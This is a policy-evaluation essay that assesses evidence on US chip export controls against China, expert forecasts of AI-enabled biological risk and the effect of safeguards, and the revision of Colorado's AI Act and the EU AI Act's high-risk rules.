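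Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. It started with indictments and news reports, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left the legal supply chain. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling, it arrived at about 530,000. It also made a separate calculation from the number of dealers in China and the volumes they handle, which gave about 700,000.

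The two results are reassuringly close, but nobody knows how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80%. If all the allegations were true, 300,000 detected H100-equivalents would mean a total of 3 million at the lowest rate and 375,000 at the highest. Customs records provide some separate support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion.

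Smugglers get some chips past the controls, but their prices suggest that the controls still limit supply. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which few buyers would pay if they could get enough chips legally.

An evaluator would also need to know how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Chinese companies would have bought a tenth of those (an illustrative share), that is 2.3 million in one year, more than three times what smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. So the controls have probably kept many more chips out of China than smugglers have brought in.

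### Less computing power

Huawei cannot yet make up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so its output would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home.

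Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted its cooling units in satellite images, estimated from these how much power the computers could draw, and worked out how many chips that would support. Their central estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

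Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, only about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. Horinger is a fair choice for the comparison, since Epoch AI found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. But a country's largest site is a poor guide to its total computing power, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

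The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gap the controls caused. American companies spend more. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Horinger might have been much smaller than Colossus 2 even without the controls. But Chinese companies might have planned to spend more if they could have bought the chips.

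### Weaker or later models

People disagree even about how far Chinese models are behind US models. Brookings puts the lag at "several months or more". The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* cites Stanford researchers who concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". Both could be right, because a model six months behind can score almost as well as the best models on a test where the best scores are already near the maximum.

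In AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, forecasters expected China to be only three to six months behind even if America had five times the computing power. They reasoned that American companies divide their chips among many competing projects and other uses, while China could concentrate its chips on one project. If they are right, the controls could cut China's computing power sharply but delay its best models by only a few months.

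DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips is mostly evidence about running models, which is easier than training them. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but could not complete the run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei has since made progress. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) reports that Huawei pretrained a model with 505 billion parameters entirely on its own chips. Tom's Hardware describes a Huawei-led team that used at least 1,000 Huawei chips for the later stages of training on a DeepSeek model. These projects show that training on Huawei chips is possible, but not that it can produce a model as good as the best American ones.

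Chinese developers can also save computing power through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model.

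A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its explanation, because American officials would rather not concede that Chinese engineers overcame the controls, and Chinese developers would rather not attribute their progress to OpenAI's work.

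The official's explanation is also a weaker defence of the chip controls than it seems. If distillation lets developers keep up with little computing power, the controls may have reduced China's computing power as intended and still failed to hold back its models. The remedy would then be to stop distillation, and tighter chip limits might add little.

The last step, from later Chinese models to a safer world, has the least evidence. A lead improves safety only if someone uses it to slow down or do more safety work. Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was that less careful companies would overtake it, and many of those companies are American. An evaluator could look for launches that an American developer delayed, and ask whether it would still have delayed them with Chinese competitors closer behind. The evaluator could also ask whether the controls have made China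 more or less willing to negotiate, since they give the United States something to trade but also cause resentment.

### What stockpiles do to the timing

Chips bought before an export control takes effect keep working for years, and buyers who expect a control will stock up. The control can therefore seem to do nothing, or even to backfire, before it begins to work.

A hypothetical country owns 100 units of computing power and would normally add 100 a year. Its companies expect a ban, so they buy 200 units in the year before it. Afterwards, they can get only 20 a year.

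| | Computing power with the ban | Computing power without it |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the ban | 300 | 200 |
| One year after | 320 | 300 |
| Two years after | 340 | 400 |
| Three years after | 360 | 500 |

After one year, an evaluator would find that the ban had increased the country's computing power. Two years later, the country would have 28% less than without the ban. Any effect on models would come later still, because companies need time to install chips and train models on them.

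China has had several chances to stock up. Its companies could buy slower versions of Nvidia's chips until October 2023, and they imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the halt in April 2025. They also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI calculates that the stockpile was enough for one to two million Huawei chips and expects it to run out in 2026.

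The memory stockpile makes Huawei look more self-sufficient than it is. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026, Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 use foreign memory that was stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025, and another 80,000 use memory smuggled more recently. Half, or 750,000, use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make. Only 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, runs almost entirely on the 910C. Analysts who took that chip apart found memory from South Korea and processors made in Taiwan, so the site is poor evidence that China can already manage without foreign suppliers.

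"It works, but with a delay" can also become an excuse that no evidence could refute, so anyone who uses it should say when the delay ends. For memory, Epoch AI's estimate implies that the effect should be visible from 2027.

### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the controls work with a delay, reducing China's computing power now and causing its models to fall further behind as old stocks of chips run out. The rival hypothesis is that the controls fail because China gets round them, or backfire because they speed up its efforts to make its own chips.

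The table compares the hypotheses on three pieces of evidence. A likelihood ratio above 1 favours the controls. All the probabilities are illustrative, and each figure in the last column starts from 50%.

| Evidence | Chance if controls work with a delay | Chance if they fail or backfire | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that they work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 comes close to the best American models in January 2025 | 60% | 75% | 0.8 | 44% |
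| DeepSeek runs a model on Huawei chips in December 2026 | 70% | 85% | 0.8 | 45% |
| Huawei produces less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 | 90% | 45% | 2 | 67% |

DeepSeek's success in early 2025 was weak evidence about whether the controls would work, though many people took it as proof that they had failed. DeepSeek reported training the model behind R1 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. A clever team with chips from before the ban could have built R1 whether or not the controls would eventually work. Someone who ignored the stockpile might put the first figure at 20% instead of 60%, which would lower the ratio to 0.27 and confidence in the controls to 21%.

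The use of Huawei chips doesn't help distinguish the two readings any better. A company may use them because it can't buy enough Nvidia chips or because it has come to trust Huawei's. Fortune (2026) reported in April that DeepSeek expected to cut the price of its V4-Pro model once Huawei made more chips, which suggests both that DeepSeek relies on Huawei and that it was short of computing power.

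Huawei's low output is better evidence, but mainly against one version of the rival hypothesis. Suppose the chance of output this low is 20% if the controls have greatly sped up Chinese chip-making, and 70% if they merely leak, since a country that can smuggle chips, rent computing power and distil foreign models has less need of Huawei's chips. The 45% in the table is the average of the two. The ratio is 4.5 against the first version and only 1.3 against the second.

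If the three pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply to about 1.3, which raises confidence from 50% to 57%. Anyone who is 95% sure that the controls have worked, or that they have failed, must be relying on something other than this evidence.

Both hypotheses could also be right, at different times. The controls might hold China back until 2030 and leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Critics would still have to show that the controls made the industry stronger. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that China was developing its own chips for years before the modern AI boom, so it would have made some progress without the controls.

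### Forecasts that could fail

Leading analysts have mostly made forecasts without saying what would change their minds, but a forecast can still turn out wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations, which supports the controls, predicts that China's chip shortage will get worse. This prediction is a weak test because demand for AI is rising so fast that the shortage could worsen even if Huawei did very well.

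Epoch AI's figures allow a stricter test of the case for the controls. It forecasts that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could produce around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if smugglers supplied ten times as much memory as Chinese factories, which Epoch AI considers implausible, the share would be only about 11%. It also expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Huawei produced 5 million H100-equivalents in 2028 without large-scale smuggling, that would show this case for the controls was badly wrong.

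On the other side, Shan and Patel (2026) predict in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028 or even 2027. They call Huawei's software "already mature", whereas Epoch AI thinks it is years behind Nvidia's. Their prediction could easily come true without supporting the critics' case, because they also say that DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs, and that shortage would push it towards Huawei too.

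Epoch AI itself explains how the controls could backfire. A shortage of US chips forces Chinese developers to use Huawei's, Huawei learns from their complaints what to fix, and its improved chips then attract more developers. Epoch AI judges that this cycle has barely begun.

Some sceptics think single chips are the wrong thing to compare. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, argues that China can make up for weak chips by linking many of them into one large system. The title refers to Huang's warning against underestimating Huawei; his company, Nvidia, loses sales because of the controls. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard system has 72. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive in linking chips together. But in a system that large, data travelling between distant chips must share crowded connections, and Huawei has not published measurements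 of how much this slows the system. Results from training a large model on such a system would help settle the argument.

### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

Future evidence will be most useful where the two hypotheses predict different things.

| What to watch | If the controls work with a delay | If they fail or backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028, after the foreign memory runs out | Stalls at around 1 million H100-equivalents a year | Keeps growing quickly |
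| The lag of Chinese models in 2027 and 2028 | Grows | Stays the same or shrinks |
| The chips Chinese developers choose for training when both governments let them buy either | Nvidia's | Huawei's |
| The price of smuggled Nvidia chips | Stays well above the manufacturer's price | Falls towards it |

Developers' choice of chips would be particularly informative because it would remove the ambiguity in DeepSeek's case. Epoch AI has predicted that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, when available, for at least the next few years. Neither government currently lets them choose freely, so an evaluator would have to look at the chips they request as well as those they receive.

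The strongest single piece of evidence would be a Chinese company's model that matched the best American ones and was trained from scratch on Huawei chips, without distillation. The chance of one appearing by the end of 2028 might be 5% if the controls work and 40% if they do not (again illustrative). If one appeared, confidence in the controls would fall from 50% to 11%. If none appeared, confidence would rise only to 61%, because China might have failed to build one even if the controls did not work.

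The dispute over distillation needs a different test. If American companies blocked distillation or withheld their best models, Chinese developers could no longer train on those models' answers. Chinese models should then fall behind within a year or so if distillation is the main reason they have kept up, and keep pace if engineering matters more.

New American sales could make most of these tests unreliable. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so if the nearly 900,000 approved chips are mostly H200s, delivering them would give China about as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026. That would refill the stockpile and restart the delay. If Chinese models then kept pace in 2028, an evaluator would need dated shipment records to tell whether the controls had failed or the United States had stopped applying them.

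## Forecasting what a safeguard would do: a study of biological risk

Evaluators trying to learn whether AI safeguards prevent biological attacks have no record comparable to the shipments, prices and test scores available in debates about chip exports, because no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. One substitute is to ask well-informed people how likely an epidemic would be with and without the safeguards, and to treat the difference as an estimate of the safeguards' effect.

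The largest study of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. It asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change in 13 scenarios where AI had gained some new capability, and how much safeguards would reduce the risk.

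### From medians to an effect

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong. The abstract also gives a figure of 0.4% with safeguards, which applies to a different scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median risk in that scenario was 1.25% without safeguards, so the forecast was that safeguards would reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, not from 1.5% as the abstract could suggest.

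The estimated effect is therefore 1.25 − 0.4, or 0.85 percentage points a year, which is about nine-tenths of the risk AI had added. Since each of these epidemics would kill more than 100,000 people, the safeguards would prevent an average of at least 850 deaths a year.

That estimate is for a package of measures. All frontier models would be proprietary, with private weights and safeguards against jailbreaks, and major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The estimate does not isolate the effect of DNA screening, and no government has adopted the whole package. It also assumes that AI has already enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. If that had, for illustration, a 5% chance of happening, the scenario would add only 0.04 points to the expected benefit, though the safeguards would help in milder scenarios too.

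Subtracting one median from another can also mislead. Suppose three forecasters put the risk at 0.2%, 1.25% and 5% without safeguards, and at 0.1%, 0.4% and 4.9% with them. The median falls by 0.85 percentage points, but two of the three expect a fall of only 0.1. An evaluator should calculate each forecaster's difference first, then take the median of those differences.

### How far the forecasters disagree

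In a later survey by the same institute, individual answers varied widely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question, which also counted outbreaks that cost over $1 trillion. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more.

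The table shows how this disagreement affects the estimate. For illustration, it assumes that AI and the safeguards change every forecaster's estimated risk in the same proportions as they changed the medians.

| Forecaster's baseline | With AI, no safeguards | With AI and safeguards | Reduction (percentage points) | Deaths prevented per year, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.021% | 0.007% | 0.014 | 14 |
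| 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.85 | 850 |
| 1% | 4.2% | 1.3% | 2.8 | 2,800 |

The estimated benefit varies by a factor of 200, and half of the forecasters fall outside even this range.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, instead multiplied estimates of the number of people who could make a dangerous virus, the share of them who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack would start an epidemic. For attackers working alone or in very small groups, he put the yearly risk at 0.15%, rising to 1% if they could use AI for guidance on both the laboratory work and the planning. His baseline is close to the survey's, which he had not seen, but his 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without AI guidance and 0.15% to 13% with it.

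The two ranges depend on the same uncertain guesses, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, so if one figure is too high, the other probably is too. Their overlap therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. When 11 reviewers made their own estimates, the low and high answers differed by a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the risk of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

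### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

A conditional forecast estimates the probability of one event if another happens. The effect of a policy is the difference it would make if everything else stayed the same. Even an accurate forecast conditional on a policy may not show the policy's effect, because its adoption may be a sign of other changes that also affect the outcome.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with many people trying to make biological weapons, or calm. DNA screening halves the yearly risk of an epidemic either way, from 2% to 1% in the dangerous world and from 0.4% to 0.2% in the calm one. Governments respond to danger, so the chance that they require screening is 80% in the dangerous world and 20% in the calm one. A perfectly informed forecaster would then answer:

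- *risk if governments require screening = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.2% = 0.84%*
- *risk if they do not = 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.4% = 0.72%*

Screening halves the risk but seems to increase it, because learning that governments require screening is also a reason to think the world is dangerous. Screening could equally seem more effective than it is, if only careful governments require it and their laboratories are also safer.

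The capability scenarios have the same problem. The institute asked about AI that reached each capability by early 2026. If AI could match virologists that soon, it would probably have improved quickly at other things too, such as planning an attack or designing vaccines. Some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect those other abilities. Righetti limited this problem in one of his scenarios by specifying that the AI could not, for example, replace a top machine-learning engineer.

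The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, should be read with the same care. The median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. A law that slowed AI progress would not necessarily cut the risk by four-fifths. Progress might be slow because of technical obstacles that also make AI less dangerous, and a law would not create those obstacles.

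An evaluator can come closer to estimating a policy's effect by asking forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decided whether it was adopted. Forecasters would then have no reason to infer anything else about the world from its adoption.

### Very small probabilities

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Checking this for events with a probability of 0.3% would take thousands of forecasts, since 1,000 forecasts should yield only about three events. Most people also have little feel for the difference between 0.3% and 0.03%. Righetti gave his reviewers comparisons: about one person in 140 is a millionaire, one American in 15,000 is a Harvard student, and lightning strikes about one person in a million each year. These comparisons may make answers more consistent, but they don't test whether the answers are right.

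Righetti warned reviewers that people who break a risk into many steps and multiply the probabilities tend to underestimate it, because they forget that someone who has managed the early steps is more likely to manage the later ones. For example, a person who can make a virus may be unusually skilled and determined, and so harder to catch.

If 2028 ends without an epidemic, that will reveal little about which forecasts were accurate, because such a year is almost as likely if the risk is 1.25% as if it is 0.4%. Nobody can score forecasts that depended on a condition that never came about. Even if there is an epidemic, experts might not agree on whether it counts. The question covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and experts still disagree about whether the 1977 influenza pandemic came from a laboratory.

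### The forecast that could be checked

The institute had also asked when AI would reach each capability. The median respondent did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare AI with teams of virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, more than five years earlier than the median forecast.

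The test was meant to be hard. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed over 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, and 322 passed review. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%.

One way to respond to the error is to keep the conditional forecast and bring the danger forward. If *p* is the chance that AI has the capability, then:

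*yearly risk = p × risk with the capability + (1 − p) × risk without it*

A forecaster might think there is a 5% probability (*p*) that AI has the capability, and that the risk is 1.5% if it does. That forecaster could consistently put the overall risk at 0.3%, which implies a risk of about 0.24% without the capability. Once AI has the capability, *p* is 1 and the same forecaster should put the overall risk at 1.5%.

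But the 77 forecasters in the later survey, conducted after o3 had passed the test, still gave a median of 0.3%, so most did not answer as if the risk had risen fivefold. They were a different sample and may have expected safeguards to work, so their answers don't strictly contradict the earlier 1.5%. But they do suggest that the 1.5% was a poor guide to what informed people would believe once the condition was met.

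The other response is to doubt the test. Someone who assumed that an AI would need real laboratory know-how to match the virologists would have expected a match to come late and to be very dangerous. When it came early, that person had reason to question the assumption as well as the predicted date. Anthropic had a similar doubt about its own biological tests. Its models passed most of them, but this did not show that they could help a novice in a laboratory.

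### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

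Parry and colleagues had asked their forecasters to predict these results.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters in the 2025 study underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test, while those in the later survey overestimated how much it would help novices. Correcting only the first error would have produced a more confident and probably worse forecast of the risk.

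The trial clearly contradicts the 27% forecast, but it is much weaker evidence about how much AI helps. The median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. AI may well have helped a little, but too few people finished for the trial to show it.

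AI helped far more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This difference supports the view that the virology test measured less of the danger than forecasters assumed, at least for the models of mid-2025. Models have improved greatly since then, and the trial can't show how much current ones would help.

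### Scoring the steps

After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change compared with how much the forecasters had disagreed at the start.

Accuracy on the trial did not show whom to believe either. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people who did best on 12 questions with known answers. This group's median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18%, close to everyone else's, and the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions from 2022 that had since been resolved, so their scores also gave no reason to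 prefer one group's view of the long-term risks.

Scoring is more useful when forecasters commit in advance to what a result would mean. In the later survey, they estimated the risk of an outbreak given possible results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. They expected only 7% to succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat, and half of them gave answers between 6% and 7.5%. Those answers are closer together than the evidence justifies, because with 77 people in the AI group, chance alone would typically move the result by about three points. The forecasters had also seen each other's earlier answers.

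Forecasts about whether governments will adopt a policy are easier to score, though the score can still depend on how the question is worded. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who expected early government intervention would therefore have received no credit for a largely correct prediction.

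A government considering mandatory DNA screening could ask for forecasts it can score within a year. Before the law takes effect, forecasters would predict what share of suppliers will refuse a disguised order for a dangerous sequence, with and without the law. They would also state how each result would change their estimate of the risk. Authorised testers could then place the orders.

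## Changing laws before they apply: Colorado's AI Act and the EU's high-risk rules

Colorado and the European Union changed AI rules before they applied, so forecasters could not compare their predictions about those rules with the results. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it in May 2026, before any company had to comply. The European Union postponed its own AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In both places, legislators had good evidence that the rules would be hard to carry out, weaker evidence about their cost, and hardly any about whether they would protect people.

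### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's first law targeted algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people unlawfully because of their race, age or another protected characteristic. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers of high-risk systems and the businesses that deployed them had to use reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. The law presumed that a deployer had used reasonable care if it took steps that included assessing each system's impact, checking it every year for discrimination, and reporting any it found to the attorney general. The deployer also had to tell people about the software and let them correct their data and appeal.

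The House passed the bill by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), and asked for revisions before its duties began in February 2026. A week later, business groups warned him in AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024) that it would harm both large and small companies.

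The search for a compromise took almost two years. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) found industry and public-interest groups firmly divided on the hardest questions, including whether to keep the duty of care. In a special session in August 2025, legislators agreed only to postpone the law's start to 30 June 2026. Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that Polis then assembled a working group, which met behind closed doors and agreed unanimously in March 2026.

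Before that agreement became law, the AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 Act, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. The department argued that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. On 27 April, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to start enforcing the Act, or any law amending it, until he had written rules and the court had issued its decision.

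The replacement took 13 days from introduction to signature. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. From 1 January 2027, the new law will cover software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education and similar matters. It keeps the provisions on notice, correction and human review. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that the law removes the duty to prevent discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) adds that the law leaves out the bias audits and the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged.

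### The European postponement

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and make human oversight possible. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, meaning those not built into products such as lifts.

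In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, the resulting regulation deferred the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

The Commission's main reason was that the rules were not ready to use. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, and many member states were late appointing the authorities that would enforce the Act. Companies had also lobbied for more time. In July 2025, dozens of European firms, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause.

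### Feasibility, cost and benefit

| Evidence about | Colorado | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | State agencies disagreed about which systems the Act covered; a court halted enforcement | Standards were unfinished and some authorities were not in place |
| Cost | Businesses' warnings; estimates of the state's own costs | Companies' complaints; a 2021 Commission estimate of €6,000–7,000 for a typical system costing €170,000 |
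| Benefit | Arguments that people deserve an explanation and a chance to correct mistakes | Mostly arguments about safety and fundamental rights |

The best evidence from Colorado came from the state's own attempt to comply. In 2024, legislative analysts budgeted nothing for state agencies because the Act did not clearly apply to any system the agencies used. Software suppliers then added generative AI to ordinary products, and agencies could not agree on what the Act covered. The courts concluded that it applied to a system that gives people on probation a risk score. They requested seven staff positions to deal with this and received half a position.

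There was much less evidence on the cost of Colorado's 2024 Act than there appeared to be. The first version of Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) put the state's costs at $7.1 million or more a year, for at least 19 systems, but this estimate was for a broader replacement bill that legislators considered in the special session. That bill would have required agencies to give each affected person a list of 20 personal characteristics that had influenced the decision. The courts alone expected to send disclosures to 71,000 people a year. Legislators then reduced the bill to a delay of the Act's effective date, and the final version of the note put the bill's cost at zero.

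For the 2026 law, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) estimates a cost of $56,286, to help the attorney general write rules. It assumes that existing budgets will cover the agencies' compliance, so the two estimates are not comparable. Neither includes costs to private companies, which were the main objection to the first law, and the task force's report has no figures for these either. In October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce complained that the state still had not published a quantitative analysis of what its draft rules would cost businesses (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

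The clearest gap in the evidence concerned benefits. To estimate how much discrimination the first law would prevent, legislators needed to know how often software discriminated in Colorado and how much audits and a duty of care would reduce it. The task force reported neither. Sponsors of the replacement argued that people who lose out on a job or a home because of software deserve to know why. That may justify a right to an explanation, but it is not evidence that the law will reduce discrimination.

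Before the law took effect, researchers could have run pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's age or apparent race through hiring software and compared the scores. This would have shown legislators how much the software discriminated and given later evaluators a baseline.

### What a failed precondition can justify

Feasibility is a hoop test for benefit, meaning that a rule must be feasible to do much good, but may do little good even if it is. Unfinished standards are therefore a reason to doubt that a law would have worked in August 2026. They are almost no evidence about whether it would work once the standards were in place, because standards bodies could have been just as late whether or not it would.

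A simple comparison shows why this can justify a delay but not a repeal. Let *B* be the yearly benefit of the rules when they work properly, *C* their yearly cost, and *q* the share of the benefit they would deliver while something essential is missing. Considering only the period of the delay, waiting is better if:

*q × B < C*

If *q* is close to zero, this will hold for almost any plausible benefit, so legislators can decide to wait without knowing *B*. Suppose the rules cost €100 million a year and would deliver 10% of their benefit without standards. Waiting is right if the full benefit is €300 million a year, but wrong if it is €2 billion, because a tenth of that is €200 million, which exceeds the cost. Deciding whether to repeal the rules for good requires comparing *B* with *C* once the standards exist, and the current lack of standards is not evidence about that comparison.

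A change to a law should also address the specific problem that prompted it. The Commission originally proposed starting the high-risk rules once standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems. This addresses the lack of standards better than a fixed date alone, which could arrive before the standards are finished. In Colorado, confusion about which systems the law covered was a good reason to delay it and rewrite its definitions, but not to drop the duty to prevent discrimination. With a clearer definition, companies would have known when that duty applied.

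### Learning or pressure?

The 2026 law that replaced Colorado's AI Act did not give businesses everything they wanted, which is part of the case that the state learned from early signals. In June 2024, Governor Polis, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor announced that they wanted to regulate mainly developers and have people take appeals to the attorney general. The 2026 law still regulates the businesses that deploy the software and still gives people human review. The first law exempted deployers with fewer than 50 employees from some of its duties, but the 2026 law has no exemption based on size.

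Support for the bill was also unusually broad. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), a record of a Senate hearing, lists both the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association as supporters. Several groups, including Consumer Reports and the state's Chamber of Commerce, asked for amendments, but no listed witness opposed the bill.

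The timing of Polis's request supports the view that pressure decided the outcome. He asked for changes on the day he signed the first law, before anyone had tried to comply with it, so the difficulties that agencies later reported cannot have been his original reason. Business groups also had more chances to make their case. At the task force's October 2024 meeting, ten companies, investors and trade groups gave presentations, compared with a handful of public-interest organisations.

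The effect of federal pressure is harder to assess. The working group agreed in March and xAI sued in April, so the lawsuit cannot explain the agreement. But Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* notes that an executive order of December 2025 had already created a federal task force to litigate over state AI laws, so the group may have expected a challenge. An evaluator could check whether the signed law contains concessions on the lawsuit's points that were not in the March plan, which would suggest that the lawsuit had an effect.

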